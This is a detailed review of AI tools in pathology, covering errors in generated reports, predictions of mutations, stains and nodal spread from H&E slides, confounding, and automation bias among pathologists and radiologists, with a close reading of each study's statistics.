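Pathologists cannot rely on the wording of an AI-generated report to reveal its errors. Aubreville et al. (2026), in *Exploring General-Purpose Autonomous Multimodal Agents for Pathology Report Generation*, found that general-purpose models used proper medical terminology while making many errors in diagnosis and description. The models did better when the researchers described the tissue in words, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in finding and recognising the features.

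#### How often the reports are wrong

Measured error rates vary widely with the task. In *HARE* (2025), experts scored 600 generated histopathology reports and found that 73.3% had an incorrect diagnosis and none earned the top score. The model had only one low-resolution image per case, so these results are a poor guide to how a stronger system would perform.

The model in *Pathology Report Generation and Multimodal Representation Learning for Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (2025) did much better. Its reports scored an average of 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for the pathologists' own. The scores were similar on common moles, but on the harder lesions the model's reports scored 3.0 and the pathologists' 4.5. A pathologist who tried such a tool on a few common moles would overestimate how good it is.

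Rewriting text is much safer than describing an image. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026), a language model reorganised reports that radiologists had written. Reviewers found unsupported content in 1.0% of the X-ray reports and 1.5% of the CT reports. A low error rate for software that formats a pathologist's dictation is therefore not evidence that software that writes its own findings is accurate.

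Developers often measure quality by how closely the generated wording matches the original report. In *PathReportEval*, Singh (2026) found that such measures can overestimate quality because they are only weakly related to clinical correctness. One wrong number hardly changes the wording. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Automated Pathology Diagnosis and Report Generation* (2026) includes a prostate report that gave a convincing diagnosis and Gleason grade but listed the tumour volume as 90% instead of 5%.

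#### Tracing each statement to the tissue

The pathologist has to break the text into separate statements and find the evidence for each, as in these examples:

| Statement in the generated text | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|
| Acinar adenocarcinoma | Malignant glands on the H&E slide |
| Gleason 3+4, with 30% pattern 4 | Both patterns on the slide, in roughly that proportion |
| Tumour volume 90% | The extent of tumour measured against the extent of tissue |
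| HER2 overexpression | A HER2 stain; if the laboratory didn't do one, delete the statement |
| Mostly CD4-positive lymphocytes | Immunohistochemistry for CD4 and CD8 |
| No perineural invasion | A search of all the tissue, since no single spot can confirm it |

This procedure catches additions but not omissions. In the radiology study, the reviewers examined the 50 lowest-scoring X-ray reports and the 50 lowest-scoring CT reports. The main error was missing information in 31 of the X-ray reports and 32 of the CT reports, and unsupported content in only one X-ray report and three CT reports. The pathologist therefore also needs to compare the text with their own list of findings.

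### Checking after seeing the answer

Once a pathologist has seen "carcinoma" on the screen, they can no longer give an independent second reading. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found that when 28 pathology experts estimated tumour-cell percentages with AI, the software's number influenced their answers nearly as much as their own earlier estimates did. If the pathologist then agrees with the software, that is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who read the slide separately.

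This objection applies mainly to finding the feature and judging the size of a value, because those steps depend on visual judgement. Seeing the software's answer may make the pathologist less likely to look up the surgeon's notes, the tool's stated use or the result of an existing stain, but it can't change what is in them. A visual check is also harder to bias if it produces a definite result, such as a count. A pathologist who counts 100 cells and finds 15 tumour cells has a reason to doubt a software result of 26%, even after seeing it.

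Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's result preserves more independence, but pathologists may then reject correct suggestions. In *iSight* (Leiby, Yao and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists scored immunohistochemistry images, then saw the AI's scores and could revise their own. On the images with reference labels, they adopted the AI's answer in 21% to 34% of disagreements, depending on the feature, and rejected many answers that matched the reference. Their accuracy for the quantity of staining rose from 52% to 56%, while the AI alone reached 68%.

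## Judging predictions that cannot be seen on the slide

A pathologist can check a tumour percentage by counting cells, but has nothing to count when software uses an ordinary H&E slide to predict a gene mutation, a protein the laboratory hasn't stained for, cancer in a lymph node that isn't on the slide, or how long the patient will live. Researchers have published many such models. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026), a review that covers only cancers of the digestive system, includes 110 studies.

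### How a model predicts what the slide doesn't show

Developers train these models on H&E slides from patients whose results they already know from sequencing, immunohistochemistry, a pathologist's examination of the lymph nodes or years of follow-up. They adjust the model until its outputs match those results as closely as possible.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PulmoFoundation, a lung model built by training the foundation model Virchow2 further on 39,503 lung slides. For each task, a small added network combines the tiles into one probability. This procedure doesn't specify which features to use, so the network can use any pattern that accompanies the answer in the training slides, whether or not the mutation causes that pattern.

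Pathologists know some of these patterns. For example, colorectal cancers with microsatellite instability often contain many lymphocytes, which a pathologist can easily see. But some tumours without the instability contain them too, so examining the lymphocytes more closely can't establish whether a tumour has it. The cells that would show whether a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes are in a different piece of tissue.

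A survival prediction is harder still to check, because the event hasn't happened yet. Even years later, one patient's outcome can't show whether a stated risk of 30% was right. Researchers score these models with the C-index, which is the chance that the model gave the higher risk score to whichever of two comparable patients died sooner. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. PulmoFoundation scored 0.65 on 137 patients with lung adenocarcinoma. It scored 0.77 on 73 patients with squamous cell carcinoma, but that figure means very little because only two of them had died.

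### Nodal spread predicted from the primary tumour

Guo and colleagues tested PulmoFoundation on 1,357 consecutive patients at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou between October 2024 and November 2025. They didn't retrain the model, and the pathologists making the diagnoses couldn't see its predictions. The average AUROC across 11 tasks was 0.923. A separate crossover trial tested what pathologists do when they can see the predictions.

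The model did much worse than expected on one task, predicting from slides of the primary lung tumour whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. In retrospective testing on 88 patients, the AUC was 0.975, so a patient with nodal cancer almost always scored higher than one without. Among 386 patients in the prospective study, the AUC was 0.849. These are the results at the cut-off the researchers used:

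| | Cancer in the nodes | No cancer in the nodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 78 | 95 | 173 |
| Predicted negative | 8 | 205 | 213 |
| Total | 86 | 300 | 386 |

Of the 173 positive predictions, 78 were right, a positive predictive value of 45%. Of the 213 negative predictions, 205 were right, a negative predictive value of 96%. The paper's table gives only the average of the two, 0.707, which could mislead a reader who wants to know how far to trust a positive result. Both values are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on these same 386 patients.

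Guo and colleagues think the model responds to an aggressive appearance, which often accompanies nodal spread but doesn't prove it. They published the errors by type of tumour, and from those counts one can work out how much a positive prediction adds to what the pathologist already knows:

| Patients | Node-negative patients wrongly flagged | Patients with nodal cancer, before the prediction | Patients with nodal cancer, among those flagged |
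|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95 of 300 | 22% | 45% |
| Adenocarcinoma in situ or minimally invasive | 4 of 107 | 1% | 1 of 5 |
| Grade 2 adenocarcinoma | 24 of 75 | 7% | 11% |
| Grade 3 adenocarcinoma | 35 of 49 | 52% | 60% |
| Tumour over 3 cm | 17 of 22 | 50% | 54% |
| Tumour cells inside vessels | 14 of 16 | 65% | 67% |

Across the whole group, a positive prediction doubles the probability of nodal cancer. But if the pathologist has already seen tumour cells inside vessels, a positive prediction raises the probability only from 65% to 67%. The model gave a positive prediction for 43 of the 46 patients with this finding, so for them it added little to what the pathologist already knew.

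The negative predictions also look better than they are, because about half of the correct ones (103 of 205) came from in situ and minimally invasive adenocarcinomas, which pathologists already know rarely spread. Without those patients, the model wrongly flagged 47% of the node-negative cases, and its negative predictive value was 93%.

This pattern fits the researchers' explanation, though some of the groups are small and nobody re-examined the misclassified slides. A few of the 95 false alarms may have been correct, if the pathologists missed tiny deposits in the nodes.

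After an operation to remove a lung cancer, a pathologist examines the nodes anyway, so the prediction adds little at that point. It would be more useful during the operation, when the surgeon has to decide how many nodes to take. Guo and colleagues tried this on frozen sections, the quick preparations that pathologists read during surgery, but the AUC was only 0.761.

### Confounding

A model's prediction is confounded when it depends on something that merely tends to occur alongside the target. For nodal spread, the likely confounder is how aggressive the tumour looks. For a mutation, it might be the tumour's grade or another molecular change.

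Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues looked for this in models that predict molecular markers in breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026), the models were often highly accurate overall, but their accuracy fell substantially within a single group, such as high-grade breast cancers or tumours with microsatellite instability. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* (2026) reports that the study included 8,221 patients and that some predictions depended on the tumour's total number of mutations.

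One of their examples is the BRAF gene, which is often mutated in colorectal cancers with microsatellite instability. Suppose a program recognises the instability perfectly but can detect nothing about BRAF, and reports a BRAF mutation whenever it finds instability. Here are 1,000 invented patients:

| | BRAF mutated | BRAF normal | Program's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsatellite instability | 75 | 75 | All mutated |
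| No instability | 50 | 800 | All normal |

The program finds 75 of the 125 mutations (60%) and correctly classifies 800 of the 875 patients without one (91%), which gives an AUC of about 0.76. Within each row, it gives everyone the same answer, so the AUC is 0.5. The program would therefore be no better than chance for patients with instability. Doctors often order a BRAF test for these patients because a mutation makes an inherited cause (Lynch syndrome) unlikely.

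Only testing the model within subgroups reveals this problem. A pathologist can't detect it by looking at one case, because the slide does have the features of microsatellite instability, the heat map would probably mark them, and the prediction is right often enough to seem trustworthy.

The hospital can also be a confounder, as de Jong and colleagues found with foundation models. The risk is greatest with pooled collections such as The Cancer Genome Atlas, which many developers use to train models that predict mutations and survival. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) showed in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that the atlas's slides carry signatures of the hospitals that contributed them, and that these signatures affect the models' accuracy.

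A confounded prediction can still be useful. If instability and BRAF mutations occur together just as often at a new hospital, the hypothetical program will perform equally well there and could help decide which patients to test first. But it may add little to what the pathologist has already reported. The University of Warwick reports that on some tasks AI was just over 80% accurate, while using the tumour's grade alone gave about 75%.

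### Predicting EGFR mutations with cut-offs fixed in advance

The best evidence that such a prediction can be useful comes from lung adenocarcinoma. Patients whose tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene should usually start with a drug that targets it, so doctors need to check for the mutation before treatment. Because full sequencing takes two to three weeks, many hospitals also run a rapid test that takes about two days. The rapid test misses some mutations and uses up tissue. Lung biopsies are tiny, and after the rapid test, up to a quarter of them have too little tissue left for sequencing.

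In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a program called EAGLE to predict EGFR mutations from the H&E slide, using 5,174 slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. They proposed two cut-offs. Patients with very low scores would count as negative and those with very high scores as positive, without the rapid test. Everyone in between would still get it. All positive patients would go on to sequencing, partly because EAGLE can't tell which EGFR mutation is present, and different mutations need different drugs.

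The researchers chose three pairs of cut-offs on earlier patients, then applied them to 197 new primary tumours over four months in 2024. It was a silent trial, meaning that the results didn't affect anyone's care. The AUC was 0.890. The predictive values below are for the whole procedure, including the rapid tests that remained:

| | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Rapid tests avoided |
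|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test for everyone (1,685 past patients) | 98.8% | 95.4% | None |
| Strictest cut-offs, earlier patients | 99.1% | 95.4% | 25% |
| Strictest cut-offs, new patients | 100% | 97.1% | 18% |
| Loosest cut-offs, earlier patients | 98.1% | 95.2% | 43% |
| Loosest cut-offs, new patients | 98.4% | 96.3% | 43% |

Accuracy held up on the new patients, although the strictest cut-offs saved fewer tests than expected. The trial, with 197 patients, was too small to rule out a small loss of accuracy compared with the rapid test, but it does show that the cut-offs weren't just fitted to the earlier patients.

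Among patients with a high score but no EGFR mutation, Campanella and colleagues found other mutations that drive cancer in a related way, in the genes ERBB2, MET or ROS1. EAGLE may therefore be detecting an appearance that several mutations share. A pathologist who looked again at such a slide would presumably see the same appearance, and only sequencing would show that the patient needs a different drug. The low scores in patients who did have an EGFR mutation mostly came from samples of loose cells, biopsies that were largely blood, and tumours with an unusual appearance for this mutation, all of which a pathologist can recognise on the slide.

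### Skipping a stain because the model predicts it

Guo and colleagues propose a similar way to order fewer immunohistochemistry stains. Pathologists often order a panel of stains to distinguish adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma of the lung. TTF-1, Napsin-A and CK-7 point to adenocarcinoma, while P40 and P63 point to squamous cell carcinoma. PulmoFoundation predicts the result of each stain from the H&E slide. If it predicts a positive result with enough confidence, the pathologist could skip that stain.

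By this rule, the hospital could have deferred 323 of 726 stain orders (44.5%). The prediction was right for 312 of the 323, a pooled positive predictive value of 0.966. By marker, the results were:

| Marker | Stains deferred | Wrong predictions | Tumours positive for the marker overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTF-1 | 135 of 246 | 5 | 76% |
| CK-7 | 96 of 128 | 4 | 82% |
| Napsin-A | 52 of 142 | 2 | 52% |
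| P40 | 23 of 152 | 0 | 30% |
| P63 | 17 of 58 | 0 | 59% |

The researchers decided in advance that each marker should have a positive predictive value of at least 95%. But they tried different cut-offs on the same patients and kept the lowest one that met this target. The pooled value of 0.966 therefore could not have been below 0.95, and it doesn't show that the cut-offs would meet the target in other patients. The search probably mattered less for TTF-1 and P63, whose cut-offs were 50%, than for Napsin-A and P40, which needed cut-offs of 90%. Guo and colleagues call the cut-offs candidates for future testing. They have to be tested on a new group of patients, as Campanella and colleagues did with theirs.

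Some markers also have a good chance of missing the target. The 95% confidence intervals for TTF-1, CK-7 and Napsin-A extend below 0.95, to between 0.90 and 0.93. The paper gives an interval of 1.000 to 1.000 for P40 and P63, but only because the researchers resampled their own cases to calculate it. Resampling 23 correct predictions can never produce a wrong one. With no errors in 23 predictions, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 12%.

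The errors also affect the patients for whom the stain matters most. Most of these tumours were positive for CK-7, so a negative stain is more informative than a positive one. The model would have called four of the 23 CK-7-negative tumours positive, and the laboratory would not have stained those four.

Guo and colleagues argue that one wrong marker does little harm because pathologists interpret the panel as a whole. This is reasonable for real stains, which are separate chemical tests, but less convincing for predictions, because all five come from the same H&E image. If a squamous cell carcinoma looks like an adenocarcinoma, the model could wrongly predict TTF-1, Napsin-A and CK-7 together, and the three results would seem to support each other. A pathologist who orders TTF-1 because the H&E appearance is ambiguous needs evidence from another source, which a prediction from the same image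 can't provide.

The prospective study couldn't test the hardest cases either. The researchers excluded 45 resections because the H&E slide wasn't enough for a definite diagnosis and further stains were either unavailable or inconclusive.

### Whether the savings are worth the risk

The argument for using these predictions is strongest where the only alternative is a poor test or none. Campanella and colleagues cite estimates that 24% to 28% of lung cancers in the United States never get an EGFR test, and testing is rarer in many other countries. EAGLE used no tissue and gave its result a median of 44 minutes after the sample reached the molecular laboratory. At a hospital that relies on sequencing alone, a negative prediction could let some patients start chemotherapy or immunotherapy weeks earlier.

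However, a patient with a wrong negative result could start the wrong treatment, and nobody has yet shown that patients do better when doctors act on these predictions. Both the EAGLE trial and the PulmoFoundation study kept the results out of clinical care. Each also took place at the hospital that had supplied training slides, and accuracy can be lower elsewhere. PulmoFoundation's AUC for EGFR mutations fell from 0.890 on slides from the hospital where the researchers trained that predictor to 0.751 on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

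The risk of relying on a prediction depends largely on whether a later test can correct it. EAGLE replaces a rapid EGFR test, and sequencing can still correct an error later if there is enough tissue. When a laboratory skips a stain, there may be no later test to catch a mistake. The laboratory also stops collecting the results that would show whether the model is getting worse, unless it keeps staining a sample of those cases. The case for skipping the rapid EGFR test is therefore considerably stronger than the case for skipping the lung stains, at least until someone tests the stain cut-offs on new patients.

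### What the pathologist can still check

The pathologist can't confirm the prediction by looking at the slide, but can check whether the slide was suitable for making it. EAGLE's AUC was 0.90 for primary tumours and 0.75 for metastases in one large test set, and the model tended to do better on samples with more tissue. A prediction from a bloody sample of a bone metastasis deserves little trust, whatever its score.

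Pathologists can next compare the prediction with the tumour type. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* describes a model that classified most image patches from mucinous breast cancers as negative for the oestrogen and progesterone receptors, although these tumours are mostly positive. A pathologist who recognises a mucinous cancer would have good reason to doubt that result. PulmoFoundation predicted nodal spread for 2 of 46 adenocarcinomas in situ. If the diagnosis is right, these tumours haven't invaded and can't have spread.

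In less clear-cut cases, pathologists can consider how common the marker is among similar patients. A positive prediction is more likely to be wrong when the marker is rare, for the same reason that a cancer alert is more likely to be wrong in screening. About half of the adenocarcinomas that Guo and colleagues used to develop their predictor had EGFR mutations, compared with 14% of those from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

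These comparisons catch strange errors, but most errors look plausible. PulmoFoundation's false alarms typically involved high-grade or large tumours that looked likely to have spread. A pathologist would have been right to find these predictions plausible, even though the lymph nodes were clear.

For this reason, the pathologist also needs to know how well the program performs among patients like this one. An overall AUC doesn't show that, so the laboratory has to ask the developer for results by grade, tumour type, sample type, related markers and patient group. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* (2026) tested EAGLE and another program, DeepGEM, on slides from 1,759 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. The two had been almost equal on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, with AUCs of 0.89 and 0.88. In Boston, EAGLE's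 AUC was 0.83 and DeepGEM's was 0.68, and performance varied with the patients' ancestry. About 40% of the Boston slides came from metastases, which probably explains part of the drop.

Only a confirmatory test can show whether the prediction is right for a given patient. That test is sequencing for a mutation, staining for a protein, and microscopic examination of the lymph nodes for nodal spread. Guo et al. and Campanella et al. both say that their mutation predictions don't replace such tests. If the prediction and the test disagree, the pathologist should normally report the test result, after checking that the sample contained enough tumour. For example, one EGFR-positive patient in the EAGLE trial had a biopsy that was mostly blood, with the mutation in fewer than 5% of the DNA copies. The program's score was an inconclusive 0.43, and the sequencing result was itself close to the test's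 detection limit.

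## How automation bias changes a pathologist's reading

A pathologist usually sees an AI result before checking it, which can change how closely they look and what they conclude. Suppose a program reports that 40% of the cells in a colon biopsy are tumour cells, when the true figure is 20%.

A pathologist who trusts the program may search the slide less carefully. They might glance at the overlay and never examine the area full of lymphocytes that the program has counted as tumour. Searching less probably does the most harm when the program has missed a lesion and marked nothing, because then nothing draws the pathologist's eye to it.

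A pathologist who looks carefully can still anchor on the figure, starting from 40% and adjusting too little, so that a field that would have looked like 20% tumour looks like 30%. This can happen even if the pathologist doesn't trust the software. Rosbach and colleagues cite the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed in 1974 that people's estimates shift towards a number even when it is irrelevant.

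The pathologist may also have made the same mistake as the program. If they had already mistaken the lymphocytes for tumour and estimated 38%, the program's 40% would seem to confirm their estimate. Researchers call this false confirmation. Agreement also tends to raise confidence, and a confident pathologist has less reason to count the cells or ask a colleague.

### How far a number pulls an estimate

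Psychologists measure the pull of a suggestion with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. If a pathologist starts at 20% tumour cells, sees the program's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5.

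Some DNA tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. A pathologist who estimates 20% would ask for microdissection or a better sample, but if the AI's result leads them to raise the estimate to 30%, the laboratory goes ahead with the test. If the first estimate was right, the test may miss a mutation, and the patient may not get a drug that would have helped.

Moving halfway toward the software's estimate is reasonable if the pathologist and the software are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, because the average of their estimates will usually be better than either one alone. But if the software's errors are typically twice as large as the pathologist's, the best weight for the software's estimate is only 0.2. A weight of 0.5 can therefore be sensible with one program and far too high with another, or with the same program on slides from a new scanner.

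For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved an average of about 30% of the way towards advice. In another study, people moved about 45% of the way towards advice from an algorithm. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI moved an average of 54% of the way towards its advice.

### The tumour-percentage experiment

In the main experiment on anchoring in pathology, Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches from breast and colorectal cancers, first unaided and then, two weeks later, with AI.

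In the second round, the screen showed the program's percentage, a typical tumour cell, a typical non-tumour cell, and an optional overlay that marked every cell. The researchers used a real program, so its mistakes were realistic. They had trained it on only one of the three image collections in the experiment. It was highly accurate on about half the patches and made large errors on many of the others.

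Half of the patches in each round had a ten-second countdown, set to match the pace of the fastest person in a pilot test. The image blurred after seven and a half seconds. Participants could still answer after time ran out.

The researchers measured accuracy by how far the estimate was from the reference percentage and by whether it fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
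|---|---|---|
| Average error, unaided | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct judgements that turned wrong with AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI lowered the average error, but at the 25% threshold it did slightly more harm than good. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 estimates and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 (7% of all assisted estimates).

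Both results can be true because an estimate can get closer to the true value and still cross the threshold. If the true value is 22%, a participant who moves from 8% to 27% reduces the error from 14 points to 5, but would now send the sample for a test it can't support. Most of the 38 cases probably weren't this close to the true value, though, since their average error was 23.6 points.

Time pressure didn't change how often participants abandoned a correct judgement, but their errors in those cases were 8.4 points larger under it. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), suggests that people under pressure moved further towards the wrong figure. That's plausible, but each average comes from only 19 cases, and the errors varied widely. A rough calculation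 that treats the cases as independent gives the difference a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

The countdown also doesn't closely resemble the time pressure of a busy day. Pathologists feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, as the researchers point out, and can spend longer on a difficult one. In the experiment, every participant lost a clear view of the image after the same few seconds, so they had less evidence as well as less time.

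#### How many chances there were to go wrong

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold and couldn't have led anyone to the wrong side. It therefore doesn't measure how often people follow the AI when it's wrong, which a pathologist would want to know.

The paper doesn't give the number of patches on which the AI was on the wrong side of 25%. If there were 5, participants made 140 estimates with a misleading figure on the screen, and 38 would be 27% of those. If there were 10, it would be 14%. Either percentage would be higher after excluding participants who were already wrong, because they had no correct judgement to change.

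Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that a review found in other medical fields. This overlap is weak support, because the percentage depends on both how often each system was wrong and how people responded.

#### Ordinary variation between two readings

Participants always read the images without AI first. By the second round, they had practised the task and seen every image once, which could explain some of the improvement attributed to AI in the table.

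People also give different answers to the same question on different days. A pathologist might estimate 22% one week and 28% two weeks later, even without seeing an AI result. If the true value is 20% and the AI happens to show 35% at the second reading, this experiment would count that change as automation bias. Ordinary variation would also produce some of the 29 corrections.

A second unaided reading by even some of the participants would have shown how many changes to expect without AI. A count of the estimates that crossed the threshold away from the AI's figure would also have helped, but the paper includes only those that crossed towards it. The large errors in the 38 harmful cases suggest that small day-to-day differences aren't the whole explanation.

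The measures of anchoring have the same problem. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts each assisted estimate from the other two numbers:

assisted estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × unaided estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The researchers conclude that the AI's figure influenced participants' second readings nearly as much as their own first figure did. But the AI's figure also contains information about the true percentage, so it would help predict a second reading even by someone who had never seen it.

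An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the true values vary across images with a standard deviation of 25 points. Participants' errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and are unrelated from one round to the next, and the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. The regression would then give the AI a weight of about 0.29 even if no participant had seen its output. In practice this weight is probably lower because people tend to repeat their own errors, but some of the 0.44 isn't anchoring.

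Under the countdown, the regression weight of the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while that of the participant's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Participants may have relied more on the AI to save effort. However, their unaided estimates were also less accurate under the countdown, and a less accurate estimate gets less weight in a regression regardless of how people use the AI.

The researchers also measured reliance directly, with a modified weight of advice that uses only the sizes of the differences:

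reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

The modified score always falls between 0 and 1, but it counts any change as reliance on the AI. If a pathologist moves from 20% to 10% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40%, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, which correctly shows a move away from the AI. The modified score is 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.25. The average modified score was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. That increase is statistically significant, but more erratic answers under time pressure could contribute to it.

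The AI's advice had a regression weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Participants seemed partly able to tell good advice from bad, but unable to disregard the bad advice completely. Again, though, a fresh reading without AI would also tend to fall nearer to whichever of the two numbers was more accurate, which could explain part of the difference.

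The AI's figure very probably influenced these pathologists, since anchoring is common in other fields and their accuracy improved. But the experiment can't establish that they gave the figure almost as much weight as their own judgement.

### When the software makes the same mistake

A pathologist can also be wrong before seeing the AI result. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for false confirmation in the same 560 assisted estimates, so their findings aren't independent of the results above.

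The researchers selected estimates that were more than 5 points off both with and without AI. In 78 of these, the AI's figure was within 15 points of the participant's own and wrong in the same direction. In another 139, the AI's figure was more than 15 points from the participant's.

| | AI close to the participant's wrong estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Regression weight of the participant's own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
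| Regression weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that pathologists gave the AI more weight when it agreed with their mistake. It's hard to be sure, because when two numbers are nearly the same, a regression gives little evidence of which one a person followed. The two groups also differ because the AI had to be wrong in the cases where it agreed with a mistake, but not in the other group.

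Participants felt surer of their wrong answers when the AI's figure was close to their own, a difference that doesn't depend on the regression. They may have felt surer about those images from the start, or the AI's figure may have falsely reassured them. False reassurance would be more worrying, because a confident pathologist is less likely to investigate.

The researchers expected time pressure to worsen confirmation bias, but found a weaker link between agreement and reliance. Without the countdown, each extra point between the AI's figure and the participant's own went with 0.65 points between the AI's figure and the final answer. With the countdown, this fell to 0.56. It would also fall if people relied more on AI when rushed, with no change in confirmation bias. Someone who always gives the AI a weight of 0.4 ends up 60% of the original distance from its figure, however far apart the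 two figures were, and a higher weight lowers that percentage. The researchers offer a similar explanation.

In false confirmation, the AI agrees with a mistake the pathologist would have made anyway, so a second opinion that might have exposed the mistake makes it look safe. Shared mistakes may also be more common than abandoned correct judgements. In the lung crossover trial by Guo and colleagues, pathologists had already been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93 readings in which they matched its error. In a study of ear infections that Rosbach and colleagues cite, physicians almost never revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and those cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

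### Experience, confidence and knowledge of the software

More experienced participants relied less on the AI in the tumour-percentage experiment. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and the reliance score fell by 0.06 with each higher band. Someone in the highest band would therefore score about 0.18 lower than someone in the lowest, which had only two participants. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues also describe young pathologists as the most vulnerable, based on a few readings of larynx biopsies. Relying less on AI isn't always better, because an experienced pathologist may also reject a correct figure.

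Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, by 0.03 for each point on the five-point scale. Those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Participants rated their confidence after submitting the estimate, so it's at least as likely that agreeing with the AI made them confident as that confidence made them careless with it.

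*Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether knowing more about a program helps pathologists decide how far to trust it. In the study, 116 pathologists and pathology students assigned Gleason grades to 12 prostate biopsies. The study compared readings made without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus information about the program's accuracy and how it reached its decisions.

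Accuracy was 87% without AI and 92% with it, a gain of a little over half a biopsy per person. (The paper also gives an odds ratio of 13.3, but the ratio calculated from those two percentages alone is about 1.7, so the percentages are easier to interpret.) Participants also decided faster with AI. The information about the program made no significant difference.

How much participants relied on the AI was related to their general belief that AI is useful, but not to their opinion of this particular tool. That's a concern, because a pathologist should trust a well-tested program more than a poorly tested one. We can't tell from an average over all the biopsies whether participants followed wrong recommendations, and faster decisions could mean that they searched less or that they hesitated less over easy cases. Meyer and colleagues caution that other tasks and explanations might give different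 results.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Researchers can measure how often people follow wrong advice by planting errors in it. In one study of mitotic figures (dividing cells), cited by Rosbach and colleagues, experts failed to reject a significant number of false labels. Pathology has no comparable experiment that breaks down the effect of wrong diagnostic suggestions by the reader's experience, so the best-known figures come from radiology.

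In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that guides what happens to the patient next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
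|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. All three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestion was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, chose the wrong category more than half the time when given a wrong suggestion. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion when its category was too high, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

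These figures probably overstate what would happen in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences for any patient. The ten correct suggestions at the start also encouraged the radiologists to trust the system.

Diagnostic Imaging reports that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, which is a more basic limitation. The table compares different mammograms, and some of those with wrong suggestions may have been hard to classify anyway. The gap between the two columns therefore doesn't measure how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy.

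Because real software has a low error rate, a radiologist or pathologist may see it give hundreds of correct results and then be less prepared for a wrong one than these radiologists were after ten correct ones. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead specialists at every level, but it doesn't show how often this happens in routine work.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times. The study had too few readers to prove that long experience fully protects against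 automation bias, and the results of Dratsch and colleagues suggest that it doesn't.

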